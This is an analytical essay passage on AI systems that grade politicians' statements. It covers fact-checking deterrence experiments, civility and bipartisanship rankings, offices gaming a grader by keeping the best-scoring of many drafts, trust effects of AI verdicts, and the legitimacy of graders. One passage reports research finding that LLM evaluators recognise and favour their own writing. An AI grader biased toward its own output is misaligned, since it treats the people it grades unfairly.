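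Some politicians can improve their grades more easily than others. *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation* (2018) models groups that differ in how easily they can game a classifier, and compares them to students whose families can or can't afford preparation for the SAT, an American college entrance test. A senator with a communications team can test and rewrite every post, while a state legislator with no staff has to guess. Keeping the rules secret may not make grading fairer. Hardt and colleagues point out that rules leak and that outsiders can often infer them from the results. People will also try to game a rule they haven't seen, as *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (2025) notes.

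### Warning letters to state legislators

Nyhan and Reifler tested whether the threat of fact-checking deters politicians from making dubious claims. Before the November 2012 election, they randomly divided 1,169 state legislators into three groups. All of them served in nine states where PolitiFact had a local affiliate. One group received three letters about the damage that a bad rating could do to their reputations and their chances of re-election, with examples of "Pants on Fire" verdicts. A second group received letters saying only that researchers were studying the accuracy of politicians' statements, and the third received nothing. The second and third groups had similar results, so Nyhan and Reifler combined them:

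| Outcome by election day | Warned | Not warned | One-sided p |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolitiFact rated a statement "half true" or worse | 4 (1.0%) | 14 (1.8%) | 0.125 |
| A media report questioned a claim's accuracy | 1 (0.3%) | 8 (1.0%) | 0.042 |
| Either | 5 (1.3%) | 22 (2.8%) | 0.028 |

The combined rate was 55% lower among legislators who were warned, which would be a large effect for three letters. But the result depends on 27 legislators. The p-values give the chance of a difference at least this large in the predicted direction if the letters had no effect. A two-sided test, which also allows for warnings backfiring, doubles them. The p-value for the combined result is then 0.056, just above the usual threshold of 0.05, and the p-value for PolitiFact ratings alone is well above it.

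Nyhan and Reifler also checked whether the letters had made legislators quieter. Warned legislators appeared in about as many news articles as the others, had about as many pages on their websites, and were about as likely to receive a PolitiFact rating of any kind. The published averages imply that PolitiFact rated about eight warned legislators, four of them badly, and about 18 others, 14 of them badly. This fits the idea that warned legislators became more accurate, though the numbers are tiny. Nyhan and Reifler acknowledge that legislators might have kept talking but made fewer specific factual claims, but they didn't test this.

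The letters also put legislators under a kind of pressure that few politicians ever face. Good Authority's *When threatened with fact-checking, politicians really will lie less often* quotes a passage telling legislators that researchers were studying their reactions to PolitiFact. The warning may have annoyed them, since 21% of the warned legislators returned an acknowledgment card, compared with 34% of those sent the neutral letter.

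*Fact-checking as a deterrent?* (Ma, 2023) reports a later conceptual replication, which tested the same idea with a different design. The warning drew on a new partnership between local media outlets and fact-checking organisations, and the experiment measured the accuracy of legislators' Twitter posts around Donald Trump's first impeachment trial. It found only limited evidence of an effect, even among legislators in the areas the partnership covered. The accuracy of posts is a more direct measure than whether a journalist complained, so this result is a good reason to doubt that warnings reliably work. Because the experiment tested only warnings, it doesn't show whether an actual bad verdict would make legislators more accurate.

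### Fact-checks of Italian members of parliament

Mattozzi, Nocito and Sobbrio (2026), in *Fact-Checking Politicians*, tested how politicians respond to real verdicts. They worked with Pagella Politica, Italy's leading political fact-checking organisation, and followed 55 middle-ranking members of parliament for 16 weeks in 2021. In each of ten weeks, they randomly picked one member who had made a false statement the week before, and then one of that member's false statements. Pagella Politica published a fact-check of the statement on Monday and tagged the member on Twitter. Advertisements around the parliament building publicised the fact-check so that the other members would also know fact-checkers were watching.

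Before the experiment, the ten members averaged 0.67 false or half-false statements a week. After a fact-check, they made 0.38 fewer a week than expected from the comparison group, a fall of more than half. The effect lasted at least eight weeks.

Some of that fall probably wasn't caused by fact-checking. Members could be selected only after a week in which they had made a false statement, and they were likely to make fewer the next week anyway. Mattozzi and colleagues therefore also compared them with members who had just made a false statement but had not been drawn. Compared with them, the fall was 0.27 statements a week, or about 40%. They also reran the analysis 1,100 times as if other eligible members had been drawn, and no rerun produced as large a fall as the real one. Only ten politicians were fact-checked, so the size of the effect is uncertain, but this is the best evidence that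 a public verdict can make a politician say fewer false things.

The evidence is less clear on what the politicians said instead. Mattozzi and colleagues conclude that fact-checking leaves the number of correct statements unchanged. Their estimate of the change is close to zero, but it is so imprecise that the number could have risen or fallen by about half. They also conclude that politicians replaced false statements with silence or unverifiable claims, and suggest that politicians were making their language more ambiguous to avoid scrutiny.

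The evidence that politicians say less after a fact-check is somewhat better than the evidence that they become vaguer. The members had made about 52 statements a week, fewer than two of them checkable. After a fact-check, the weekly total fell by an estimated 6.5 and the number of checkable statements by 0.4, so the number of uncheckable statements fell by about six. Applied to the members' earlier averages, these changes would raise the uncheckable share only from 96.7% to 97.1%. A few members may still have replaced a false figure with a vague complaint. Even the drop in the total could be chance, since it isn't significant at the usual 5% level.

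The fall in false statements probably isn't due to politicians making them elsewhere. The researchers took their data from news agencies that monitor what politicians say across the media and on their own social media accounts. If a politician moved a false claim from television to Twitter, it would usually still have been in the data, though a claim saved for a private meeting would not.

Mattozzi and colleagues doubt that the members had made honest mistakes and learned from them. Members who had received a bad fact-check in the previous year seemed to respond more strongly than those who hadn't. The researchers suggest that each further bad verdict harms a politician more than the last, perhaps because voters or party leaders lose patience. This is plausible, but only two of the ten fact-checked members had received a bad verdict in the previous year, so the comparison is very weak evidence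 for it.

In three experiments on false claims about abortion, *The Reputational Penalty* (2025) found that after seeing a fact-check, people thought less of political figures who had spread misinformation. But being corrected might also make someone angrier. In *Perverse Downstream Consequences of Debunking* (2021), Mosleh, Martel and colleagues sent fact-check links in replies to 2,000 ordinary Twitter users who had shared false political news. The users then shared lower-quality, more partisan and more toxic content. Politicians have more to lose and may react differently. The Italian experiment's main outcomes didn't include tone, so it's possible that members became more accurate and less civil.

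### What would change with an AI grader

All three experiments with politicians used human fact-checkers, so none shows how politicians respond to a grade from an AI system. In the Italian experiment, software picked out the checkable statements, but people decided whether they were true. The LSE USAPP blog's *AI fact-checks may be the best way to reduce Republicans' engagement* (2025) describes research in which AI fact-checks made Republican social media users less likely to share false information from other Republicans, but those users were members of the public.

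An AI grader would issue verdicts far more often than human fact-checkers do. Only 26 of the 1,169 American legislators received a PolitiFact rating during the 2012 experiment. Of the 55 Italian members, 31 had received a bad fact-check and 11 had received more than one, typically more than three months apart. If each bad verdict harms a politician more than the last, a grader that checks every statement should deter falsehoods much more effectively. But Nyhan and Reifler warn that politicians might become less sensitive to fact-checks if fact-checks were more common.

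A grader's errors also reduce the reward for being accurate. At GPT-5.4's error rates on PolitiFact's claims, a politician who replaced a false claim with an accurate one would only cut her risk of a "false" verdict from about 91% to 34%. If she replaced it with something too vague to check, the risk would fall to almost nothing. An error-prone grader therefore gives politicians a stronger reason to be vague than an accurate one, even if it makes the same mistakes about every party.

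### The attention that insults bring

Personal attacks bring politicians attention, which works against any incentive a civility grade gives them to stop. Jacob and colleagues counted how often CNN, MSNBC and Fox News mentioned each member of the 118th Congress. A member who devoted 5% of her statements to personal attacks got about as much coverage as one who devoted 45% to critical policy debate. Together, the 25 members who attacked most got more coverage than the 75 who attacked least. On X, posts with personal attacks averaged 606 shares and 2,369 likes, compared with 244 shares and 760 likes for critical debate.

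These figures don't show that insults caused the coverage. Famous members may attack more and also get airtime for other reasons, and a mention counts even if the presenter is criticising the member. But a politician who sees that her insults get more than twice as many shares as her policy arguments could easily conclude that insults work.

The researchers found less evidence of other rewards. Members who attacked more raised neither more nor less money, and they didn't get richer in the one year for which the researchers compared wealth. In the House, they had fewer seats on prestigious committees. They had won by larger margins, but that advantage disappeared after the researchers accounted for their tendency to represent safe districts. The election results came from November 2022, before the 118th Congress met, so they can't show how voters reacted to anything its members said or whether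 voters would punish a member for a bad civility grade.

Many of these attacks don't seem to be a response to hostile constituents either, since members from districts that disliked the other party more didn't make more personal attacks. Jacob and colleagues suggest that some members are speaking to a national audience of activists and small donors, or overestimate how extreme their own voters are.

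In the earlier model, a civility grade can change a member's behaviour only if she values a good grade enough to give up some attention for it. Most members already attack in less than 1% of their statements, so they have little to change. Among the few who attack constantly, a member who wants to be on television might even welcome the publicity of a low rank, especially if her supporters think her opponents deserve the attacks.

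The grade could have more effect through the people who control other rewards. Voters often don't know which legislators make the most attacks, and they could find out from a public record. Since many of these members hold safe seats, primary voters would probably have more influence than general-election voters. Jacob and colleagues propose that parties deny frequent attackers committee seats or campaign money and that journalists put insults in context instead of treating them as entertainment. One of them, Yphtach Lelkes, told Rovine in *Insults Get Attention, Not Results, for Some U.S. Lawmakers* that "institutional and media gatekeepers are needed." A grade might help such gatekeepers decide whom to reward, but a party leader who values a member's attacks on the other side has no reason to withhold rewards because of it. If the grade did affect careers, some members might also turn to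 coded language, which classifiers of explicit attacks can miss.

### Advertising a good grade

Sen. Jon Ossoff's office publicised his first place in the Pulse's bipartisanship ranking in a press release titled *Sen. Ossoff Named Most Bipartisan Member of Congress*. The office attributed the result to a "new study" and said he had spent the most time seeking collaboration and common ground.

The dashboard had counted statements, and a senator can talk about working with the other party more than anyone else without doing more of it. According to the release, Ossoff had also passed over a dozen bipartisan bills, but the ranking didn't measure that. He came 33rd in the Senate on a 2023 index from the Lugar Center and Georgetown University, according to JAMES Magazine's *Georgetown Study Ranks Warnock High for Bipartisanship* (2024). That index counts how often a member's bills attract cosponsors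 from the other party and how often the member cosponsors the other party's bills.

The two rankings cover different periods, and they agree more closely about some other senators. Susan Collins ranked first and Maggie Hassan third on the Lugar index, and each ranked third in her party on Polarization Research Lab's *America's Political Pulse* (2024). Ossoff's results show that "most bipartisan member of Congress" is a much broader claim than the dashboard's data could support, not that either ranking is wrong.

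Georgia's other senator, Raphael Warnock, advertised his Lugar index ranking in a press release titled *Renowned Lugar Center Ranks Senator Reverend Warnock as 14th Most Bipartisan Senator*, in which he said he was pleased to be recognised for his "tireless efforts". Each senator had publicised a ranking on which he did well. With enough graders, most politicians could find a favourable one to quote, and a voter who saw only the press releases would think nearly all of them were unusually bipartisan.

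Advertising a good grade may also raise it. The Pulse collects press releases, so a release about a senator's bipartisanship could count as several bipartisan statements. There is no evidence that Ossoff's office issued its release for this reason, and one release would make little difference among thousands of statements. But an office could easily protect a high rank by mentioning cooperation more often. A publisher could reduce this incentive by excluding statements about its own rankings and by showing the share of bipartisan talk next to a count of bipartisan bills.

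### When AI drafts the speech

Politicians who already use AI to write speeches can more easily tune them to a grader. Euronews' *Politicians are letting AI write speeches and laws without telling voters* (2026) reports that researchers found AI-written text in up to 15% of parliamentary speeches in Britain and Sweden, and that none of the speakers had told voters. An analysis by The Economist, published in Croatian as Jutarnji list's *Ovo su političari kojima umjetna inteligencija piše govore* (2026), found that AI had helped to draft about one in ten words spoken in British parliamentary debates. Politicians rarely disclose their use of AI, so these figures depend on recognising it from the text, which is prone to error. The figures also don't show that anyone used AI to get a better grade. Most of these politicians probably just wanted to save time.

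AI drafting could improve political speech. A model that can look things up might catch a wrong figure before the politician uses it, or suggest criticising a colleague's vote instead of her character. A more accurate or less abusive speech benefits the public even if the politician only wanted a higher grade.

A politician's office can ask a model for many drafts and keep the one that scores best. Suppose ten drafts all deserve a 70, but the grader's scores vary around 70 by chance, with a standard deviation of 5 points. The highest of the ten will score about 78 on average, so the office gains about eight points from the grader's error alone. This works best if the office can run the grader itself. Jacob and colleagues published their exact instructions and used a commercial model, which lets critics check the method but also makes it easier for an office to test drafts.

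A different problem arises if the same model writes a speech and grades it. If the model wrongly believes a crime figure is correct, it may put the figure in the speech and then rate it "true". It may also prefer its own style. "LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations" (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) found that models could often recognise summaries they had written and tended to score them higher than others that people considered equally good. The paper didn't study political speech, and looking for specific insults leaves a grader less room for taste than judging the quality of a summary does. Still, a publisher should test whether its model favours text it drafted, because a politician who wrote her own speech could otherwise lose points for it.

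Grading with a different model would help only if the two models make different mistakes, and models trained on similar data often make the same ones. Human raters are a better check. A publisher could have people score a random sample of speeches every few months, without seeing the model's grades, and compare the trends. If the model's grades rose by eight points while the human scores stayed the same, politicians would probably have learned to raise their grades without improving their speeches.

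## Effects on what the public believes and trusts

Suppose a governor says unemployment in her state has halved, and an AI grader labels the claim "false". A voter who sees the label may stop believing the figure. He may think less of the governor, or accept the correction and vote for her anyway. He may trust the grader more because it caught an error, or decide it works for her opponents. He may also conclude that all politicians lie and no statistic can be trusted. An experiment that measures only voters' belief in the claim is weak evidence about their opinion of the governor, their trust in the grader, or their trust in politics and the news.

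Trust in a grader also differs from the grader's trustworthiness, which depends on how often its verdicts are right. Trusting a grader more helps a reader only where the grader is more reliable than she is. Suppose she can judge 60% of political claims correctly by herself. If she adopts the verdicts of a grader that is right 80% of the time, she will be right 80% of the time too. But if the grader is right only half the time about breaking news, and she is still right 60% of the time, adopting its verdicts there will make her worse informed.

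In October 2025, MSNBC posted a video on X of large crowds in Boston at a "No Kings" protest against President Trump. A draft Community Note stated that the video was from 2017. According to CJR's *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (2025), the note was wrong and X never approved it, but screenshots of it spread, and Senator Ted Cruz relied on them for a post that he later deleted.

### Belief in the claim

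AI verdicts can change people's beliefs roughly as much as verdicts from professional fact-checkers do. *@Grok Is This True?* reports a preregistered survey experiment with 1,592 Americans. Fact-checks from language models made participants' beliefs more accurate, with effects similar in size to those in earlier studies of professional fact-checkers. The comparison is between separate studies, which may have used easier or harder claims.

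Fact-checks still seem to work when people know that AI was involved. In three experiments with 3,978 people, Chae and Tewksbury (2024, *Perceiving AI intervention does not compromise the persuasive effect of fact-checking*) told some participants that a human had written the fact-check, and others that AI had written it or had found an existing one. The fact-checks helped people tell true claims from false ones in the AI groups too.

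He, Horne and Nevo (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information*, let people question a live chatbot. Their 705 American participants each rated how much they trusted eight recent political headlines, on a five-point scale. They then discussed each headline with a chatbot based on GPT-5.1 and rated it again. The chatbot searched the web and had to begin with a verdict of true, false or unverifiable. In the first study participants used two chatbots in turn, one left-leaning and one right-leaning, and in the second they chose one of the two. The table shows the average change in trust:

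| Headline | Chatbot's verdict | First study | Second study |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | +0.93 | +1.09 |
| True | False | −0.96 | −1.02 |
| True | Unverifiable | −0.63 | +0.19 |
| False | False | −0.78 | −0.85 |
| False | True | +0.45 | +0.27 |
| False | Unverifiable | −0.49 | −0.66 |

When the chatbot wrongly called a true headline false, trust in the headline fell by about as much as it rose after a correct verdict. A wrong "true" verdict had a smaller effect, raising trust in false headlines by less than half a point. An AI grader's mistaken "false" verdict can therefore damage trust in a politician's accurate claim, even if readers can ask the chatbot questions.

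Because each participant rated the same headline twice within minutes, some of the change may come from participants trying to give the answer the researchers seemed to want. The experiment also can't show how long the effects last. In studies of human fact-checks, effects on belief usually fade but remain detectable for some time.

### Why an older experiment found no benefit

DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, reached a much less favourable conclusion. They showed 2,159 Americans 40 political headlines, half of them true, and asked some participants whether each headline was accurate and others whether they would share it. Some participants saw no fact-checks, some saw human ones, and the rest either saw fact-checks from ChatGPT 3.5 or could click to reveal them.

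The main measure was discernment, the share of true headlines a person believes minus the share of false ones. Human fact-checks raised it by 18 percentage points. Compulsory ChatGPT fact-checks lowered it by 4.5 points, a change that could easily be due to chance. This result is surprising at first, because ChatGPT correctly identified 18 of the 20 false headlines.

ChatGPT's handling of the true headlines explains most of this result. It rated only 3 of the 20 true headlines as true, 4 as false and 13 as uncertain. The human fact-checks had helped mainly by persuading people to believe true headlines, and had hardly changed belief in false ones. ChatGPT therefore did badly on the headlines where participants had the most to gain from a fact-check, although it did well on the false ones. Its errors also lowered belief in true headlines that it rated as false by 13 points, and raised belief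 in false headlines that it rated as uncertain by 9 points.

The chatbots that He, Horne and Nevo built labelled between 80% and 91% of true headlines correctly. One can estimate how much this matters by combining ChatGPT 3.5's verdicts on true headlines with the effects in the first column of the table:

average change = 0.15 × 0.93 + 0.20 × (−0.96) + 0.65 × (−0.63) ≈ −0.46

The second study's effects give a result of +0.08. So a chatbot that gave ChatGPT 3.5's verdicts would have left trust in true headlines roughly unchanged or lowered it by about half a point, even if people responded to each verdict as they did in 2026.

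He, Horne and Nevo suggest three reasons for the different results. Their chatbots could search the web and had instructions for fact-checking, their headlines were all recent, and their participants could talk to the chatbot instead of reading a screenshot. The web search and instructions probably explain much of the gain in accuracy. The two experiments also measured different things, because one compared separate groups of people and the other compared each person's ratings before and after. In both experiments, people often followed the AI fact-checker when it was wrong.

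ChatGPT 3.5 is long obsolete, but newer models have a similar weakness. The GPT-5.4 classifier described earlier called about a third of PolitiFact's accurate claims false. A grader with that error rate would still reduce trust in many true statements.

People who ask Grok for a fact-check on X have chosen to do so, unlike experiment participants who are required to read one. When DeVerna and colleagues let people choose, those who opened ChatGPT's fact-checks believed false headlines far more often than those who didn't, even when ChatGPT had called the headlines false. The fact-checks may not have caused this, since people may be more likely to open a fact-check of a headline they already find plausible. Even so, results from compulsory fact-checks may not hold on X.

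### The grader's political reputation

In the experiment from *@Grok Is This True?*, Republicans and Democrats responded differently to fact-checks when they knew that Grok had written them. Naming Perplexity produced no such split. Grok belongs to Elon Musk's company, and many Americans have strong opinions about Musk, so participants may have assumed from the name that the checker favored one side.

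The political slant of the chatbot mattered much less in the experiment by He, Horne and Nevo. They told each chatbot to express left-wing or right-wing principles and limited its searches to outlets such as Mother Jones or Breitbart. Most participants noticed the slant, but they usually changed their minds anyway. The exception was when a true headline favoured the other side. Trust then rose less if the chatbot confirming it also seemed to belong to that side than if the chatbot was more moderate. A conservative, for example, has some reason to be suspicious when a left-wing chatbot confirms good news for Democrats.

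One explanation for the difference is that the chatbots in this experiment were new to everyone and gave reasons with sources, whereas Grok already had a reputation. Both chatbots had to consult professional fact-checkers where possible, so they usually reached the same verdict despite their different political leanings. A partisan grader that reached partisan verdicts might lose the other side's trust much faster. People also tend to avoid a grader that leans the other way if they have a choice. In the second study, 89% of liberals chose the left-leaning chatbot and 64% of conservatives chose the right-leaning one.

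An accusation of bias can weaken an AI system's influence even if the system doesn't change. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, had 2,144 Americans discuss a mistaken economic belief with ChatGPT, such as the belief that tax cuts pay for themselves. ChatGPT's task was to change their minds while staying truthful. Before the discussion, some participants read that ChatGPT's training data favoured sources from the opposing party, and saw a photograph of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, with one of that party's politicians.

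Without a warning, agreement with the mistaken belief fell by an average of 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. With the warning, it fell by 0.86 points, 28% less. The share of participants who completely reversed their view dropped from 34% to 22%. Those who read the warning wrote more and argued more, so they were not simply ignoring ChatGPT. The warning's effect did not clearly differ between Democrats and Republicans.

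This gives politicians another reason to attack a grader that gives them bad marks. But ChatGPT kept nearly three-quarters of its influence after the warning, and an attack may do less damage if the grader's publisher can answer it. Republicans don't automatically reject AI corrections of their own side. In the experiment reported on the LSE USAPP blog, all 1,450 participants were Republicans, and AI fact-checks reduced their engagement with invented posts endorsing real statements by Donald Trump. Liking or sharing a post is different from believing it, though, and someone may stop sharing a claim only to avoid embarrassment.

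### Opinion of the politician

Voters can accept that a politician was wrong without changing their opinion of her. Nyhan, Porter and colleagues tested this in *Taking Fact-checks Literally But Not Seriously?* with two experiments during the 2016 American presidential campaign, one using a claim from Trump's convention speech and the other a claim from a televised debate. In the first, some participants also read a statement by Trump's campaign chairman, Paul Manafort, disputing the fact-check. The fact-checks made people's beliefs more accurate, including those of Trump's supporters, but had no measurable effect on attitudes toward him.

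This may be rational. Someone who supports a candidate because of abortion or taxes has little reason to switch after learning that the candidate got a crime figure wrong, especially if she assumes that the opponent also gets figures wrong. The result may be partly specific to Trump. Reason quotes the researchers acknowledging that they didn't test a false statement by Hillary Clinton, and that Trump's reputation for exaggeration may have prepared his supporters to excuse him.

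*The Reputational Penalty*, the abortion study mentioned earlier, found that fact-checks did lower people's opinions of political figures. Opinions of less familiar politicians may be easier to change, because voters know less about them. If so, a grader would affect a state legislator's reputation more than a president's.

An AI grader that checks everything could publish a record of many false statements, which might matter more to voters than a single correction. In "They Might Be a Liar But They're My Liar" (2020), Swire-Thompson and colleagues showed Americans a mixture of fact-checked true and false statements by politicians. Participants' feelings toward the politicians didn't change when true and false statements were equally common. When false statements were much more common, feelings became more negative in both parties, but the effect was extremely small. A long list of bad verdicts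 therefore seems unlikely to turn many supporters against a well-known politician, though a small change could still decide a close primary.

All of these experiments tested truth verdicts, and a civility rating could have a different effect. In "The Montagu Principle" (2018), the psychologists Jeremy Frimer and Linda Skitka found that uncivil remarks lowered people's approval of the politician who made them, even among supporters. Their participants saw the remarks themselves, whereas a rating of 3 on the Dignity Index is more abstract, and a supporter may dismiss it as the publisher's opinion. Printing the insult next to the rating would probably influence voters more.

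### Trust in other information

Fact-checks can also affect belief in statements that nobody has checked. In three survey experiments with 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong, Hoes and colleagues (2024) tested fact-checks, tips on spotting misinformation and news coverage about misinformation. Wack and Warren report that all three reduced belief in false information but also made factual information seem less credible. People had apparently become more suspicious in general, not just better at spotting falsehoods.

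Wack and Warren cite a review of 67 experimental articles, which found that people are worse at recognising true news than false news. A grader that publishes mostly "false" verdicts could make people still more likely to doubt true news, even if every verdict is right.

Labels can increase belief in unlabelled claims in the same feed. Pennycook and colleagues (2020) called this the implied truth effect. They found that people rated headlines without warnings as more accurate when some false headlines carried warnings than when none did.

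Suppose that 40 of 100 claims are false, and a grader labels half of the false ones and none of the true ones. Of the 80 claims without a label, 20 are false, so the chance that an unlabelled claim is false has fallen from 40% to 25%. A reader who trusts those claims more is reasoning correctly, unless she thinks the grader checks more than it does.

On X, a missing Community Note is almost no evidence that a post is accurate. In Wack and Warren's sample of posts that users had asked Grok about, X displayed a note on 7.0% of the posts Grok rated false and 1.6% of those it rated true. If Grok was right about all of them, a reader who knew these figures and saw no note on a post should lower her estimate of the chance that it was false from 48.6% to only 47.2%.

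The two effects are compatible. A fact-check may make someone more suspicious of what she reads later, while a warning on one post in a feed suggests that somebody has checked the others. Publishing positive verdicts could help with both problems. In a second experiment by Pennycook and colleagues, the implied truth effect disappeared when some true headlines were labelled as verified by fact-checkers, because people could no longer assume that an unlabelled headline had passed a check. Grok can publish positive verdicts, unlike Community Notes, but they help only if they are right.

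Civility grades could raise or lower trust in politics. In experiments for "The New Videomalaise" (2005), Diana Mutz and Byron Reeves had actors play candidates in a televised debate, and viewers who saw a rude version trusted politicians less than those who saw a polite one. A website that collected the worst insults in Congress might have a similar effect. But America's Political Pulse also shows how rare attacks are, which could reassure someone who knows Congress mainly from clips of arguments.

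### Trust in the grader

Glauser (2026) reports in *As Social Media Scales Back Fact-Checking, Can Technologies Fill the Gap?*, a news feature in a medical journal, that researchers know much less about public views of AI fact-checking than of human fact-checking. In one survey question, Wack and Warren asked 1,000 American adults in September 2026 how often Grok answers "true" when someone asks it to judge a claim. The median answer was between 45% and 54%, which is fairly realistic because Grok's clear verdicts split roughly evenly between true and false. But the question didn't measure whether people thought those verdicts were correct.

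A label can influence people who don't trust its source. Glauser describes a study led by Cameron Martel, a marketing professor at Johns Hopkins University, in which more than 14,000 Americans saw true and false headlines. Warnings from fact-checkers reduced belief in false headlines by nearly 28% and willingness to share them by about 25%. Among people with little trust in fact-checkers, the warnings still reduced willingness to share by more than 16%, so a survey that finds low trust in a grader doesn't show that people ignore its verdicts.

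The public seems to care about who makes the judgment and how. In another study by Martel and colleagues, both Democrats and Republicans preferred expert fact-checkers to ordinary people. But they considered a jury of ordinary people at least as trustworthy as experts if it was large, had equal numbers from each political group and had discussed the question. Community Notes, whose raters don't deliberate together, meets only some of these conditions, and a single AI model meets none.

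Evidence that people prefer Community Notes to expert fact-checks is weaker than it may appear. *Asking Grok* cites a 2024 experiment by Drolsbach, Solovev and Pröllochs as showing that people trust the notes more, but that experiment compared notes that explained why a post was misleading with warning labels that gave no explanation. People on both sides of politics trusted the notes more, mostly because of the explanations and not because volunteers wrote them. A fairer comparison would give experts and volunteers the same space to explain their verdicts. For AI graders, the result suggests that people will trust a verdict with reasons more than a bare score, although a persuasive explanation can also make a wrong verdict more convincing.

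Trust can change quickly when control of an institution changes. AP-NORC's *State of the facts 2026* (2026), an American survey, found that the share of Republicans with a great deal or quite a bit of trust in federal agencies rose from 26% in 2024 to 49% in 2026. Among Democrats it fell from 72% to 41%. The agencies can't have become both much more and much less reliable, so many people must have been responding to who was in charge, though the agencies may have changed too. Public trust in an AI grader could shift in the same way if its owner took a side.

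So far, few people may be forming opinions of AI graders from experience. In the same survey, 11% of Americans used AI chatbots for news, up from 6% two years earlier. Grok's answers are public, but Mei, Wolfe and colleagues found that half of them had 20 or fewer views after 48 hours. The survey experiments show only how verdicts affect the people who read them.

### Whether AI answers replace human notes

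People contributed less to Community Notes after Grok began answering questions under posts on X in March 2025. Indicator describes a working paper by Yingxin Zhou and Jingbo Hou that used data from the three months before Grok's arrival to project Community Notes activity without it. In the three months afterwards, the numbers of note requests, contributors, notes and ratings were all significantly below the projection. X hadn't yet admitted AI note writers, so the decline was in human contributions.

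One possible explanation is that users who doubt a post can get a quick answer from Grok and may not bother to request a note. Volunteers may then feel their work is less useful, since they see fewer requests and an AI answer already under the post. *@Grok Is This True?* also reports a substantial fall in proposed notes and suggests that AI checks may be substituting for Community Notes, but says its data give no evidence of cause.

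Zhou and Hou's projection assumes that the earlier trend would have continued. That is doubtful because the three months before Grok's arrival included Trump's inauguration and the Los Angeles wildfires, which gave volunteers an unusual amount to check, so contributions might have fallen in the spring anyway. X could also have changed something else at about the same time, and a before-and-after comparison would not separate the effect of that change from Grok's.

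Community Notes also had weaknesses unrelated to Grok. *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (2025) reports that the number of people writing notes each month levelled off at around 40,000 in the second half of 2024. Since the start of that year, the top 1% of writers had produced 36% of all the notes that raters found helpful. If a few hundred of these people tired of the work, output would fall noticeably. Indicator reports that X never publishes roughly 90% of volunteers' notes, which gives them reason to get discouraged.

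*Asking Grok* studied 69,157 posts that users had asked Grok about in its first three months. After accounting for a post's popularity and other features, the study found no significant relationship between the number of questions to Grok and whether the post received a note request or a helpful note. It concluded that the two systems mostly run in parallel. This is some evidence that Grok is not replacing Community Notes, but the study compares posts with one another, so it would miss volunteers who had left the program altogether because of Grok.

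A better test would compare busy times when X limits Grok's answers to paying subscribers with equally busy times when it doesn't. If requests for notes were consistently higher when the limit applied, that would be good evidence that people use one system in place of the other.

If Grok is replacing Community Notes, the public gets answers sooner, but fewer people see them. In Wack and Warren's sample, the median displayed note appeared 7.3 hours after someone first asked Grok about the post. But X attaches a displayed note to the post itself, where every later reader can see it, while few people see a reply from Grok. Grok also disagrees with some notes. Glauser reports that Grok and Perplexity rated as true between 21% and 28% of the posts that Community Notes had found misleading.

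AI graders also depend on human work. Grok corrected itself about the airport video by citing a Community Note, and He, Horne and Nevo instructed their chatbots to consult sites such as Snopes. If AI answers drew readers and volunteers away from human fact-checking, AI graders would have less reliable evidence about new claims and might judge them less well. The 29 fact-checkers interviewed for *Fact-checking at a crossroads* (2026) thought that AI note writers could support professionals but not replace them. They have an obvious interest in that conclusion, but when the answer isn't online yet, someone still has to find it, for example by telephoning a hospital or requesting a document.

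## What would make a grader legitimate

A grader is legitimate if its publisher has the right to issue public verdicts on what politicians say. This is separate from whether the grader is accurate, lawful or widely accepted. Suppose a candidate secretly funds a fact-checking site that calls itself independent and examines only her opponent. Every verdict could be correct, the arrangement could be legal, and voters could trust the site until they learned who funded it. Most people would still say the site had no right to pose as an impartial judge of the race. A newspaper that makes an honest mistake about a senator, by contrast, keeps its right to write about her.

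Political theorists developed their accounts of legitimacy for governments. *Interdependence and Democratic Legitimation* (Scharpf, 1998) describes input legitimacy, which comes from decisions that express what citizens want, and output legitimacy, which comes from decisions that serve their common interest. *Is there a deficit of throughput legitimacy in the EU?* (Schmidt, 2019) discusses a third kind, throughput legitimacy, which depends on how well the process in between works, including how open and accountable it is. For a grader, input concerns who chose the definitions and whose judgments the model learned from, throughput concerns how it selects, checks and corrects, and output concerns whether voters end up better informed.

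Schmidt argues that good results can partly make up for weak participation, and vice versa, but that a good process can't make up for the lack of either. A bad process can discredit both. Charges of nepotism and abusive contracting brought down the European Commission under Jacques Santer in 1999 and obscured what it had achieved. Publishing a grader's code does little for its legitimacy if the grader is often wrong and nobody outside the organisation had a say in its definitions. But if voters learned that a donor had picked the statements to be graded, they would reasonably doubt even the correct verdicts.

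Scharpf's theory doesn't fit graders perfectly. It is meant to explain why people should obey decisions they dislike, but nobody has to obey a grade. A senator can still repeat a claim that was graded "false."

### The argument from free criticism

The simplest defence of graders starts from this difference. Anyone may criticise a politician, and a grade is a form of criticism, so a publisher needs no special right to issue one. On this view, PolitiFact needs no more entitlement to rate a senator than a columnist needs to criticise her.

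We can test the defence by keeping the model the same and changing the publisher. Suppose a model labels 5% of accurate statements "false". A candidate named Ruiz correctly says that the state cut its flood budget by a third, and the model labels her claim "false".

If a newspaper publishes the verdict, Ruiz can reply in a rival paper, and readers who know the newspaper's politics can take that into account. The mistake may lose her votes, but so may an unfair editorial, and hardly anyone thinks newspapers need permission to print one.

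A university may have fewer readers than the newspaper, but it presents the verdict as research. It has no editorial line for readers to allow for, so they are more likely to take the label as a finding than as an opinion. The university is as free as the newspaper to criticise Ruiz, but because it claims to be neutral, it should also be able to show, for example, that it tested the model on both parties.

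If the platform that carries Ruiz's post publishes the verdict, everyone who sees the post sees the label. She can't move to a rival platform without leaving her audience behind. The platform also decides how many people see her posts, so it could go beyond criticising her and show her posts to fewer people because of the label.

An election authority has the most power over a candidate because it runs the contest she is trying to win. Even if its label on her speech carried no penalty, many voters would read it as an official ruling, and there is no second election authority to disagree. If the governor she is running against appointed the authority's members, she would have good reason to suspect them, however accurate the model was.

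So the first premise, that anyone may criticise a politician, is true of private speakers but not of officials acting in their official role. A polling clerk may call Ruiz a liar at dinner but not on the ballot paper. The second premise, that a grade is criticism, is true of the newspaper's verdict. It is only partly true of the platform's, because when a company labels speech it distributes, the label can also work as a sanction. All four cases had the same error rate, so accuracy can't explain why the last two seem worse.

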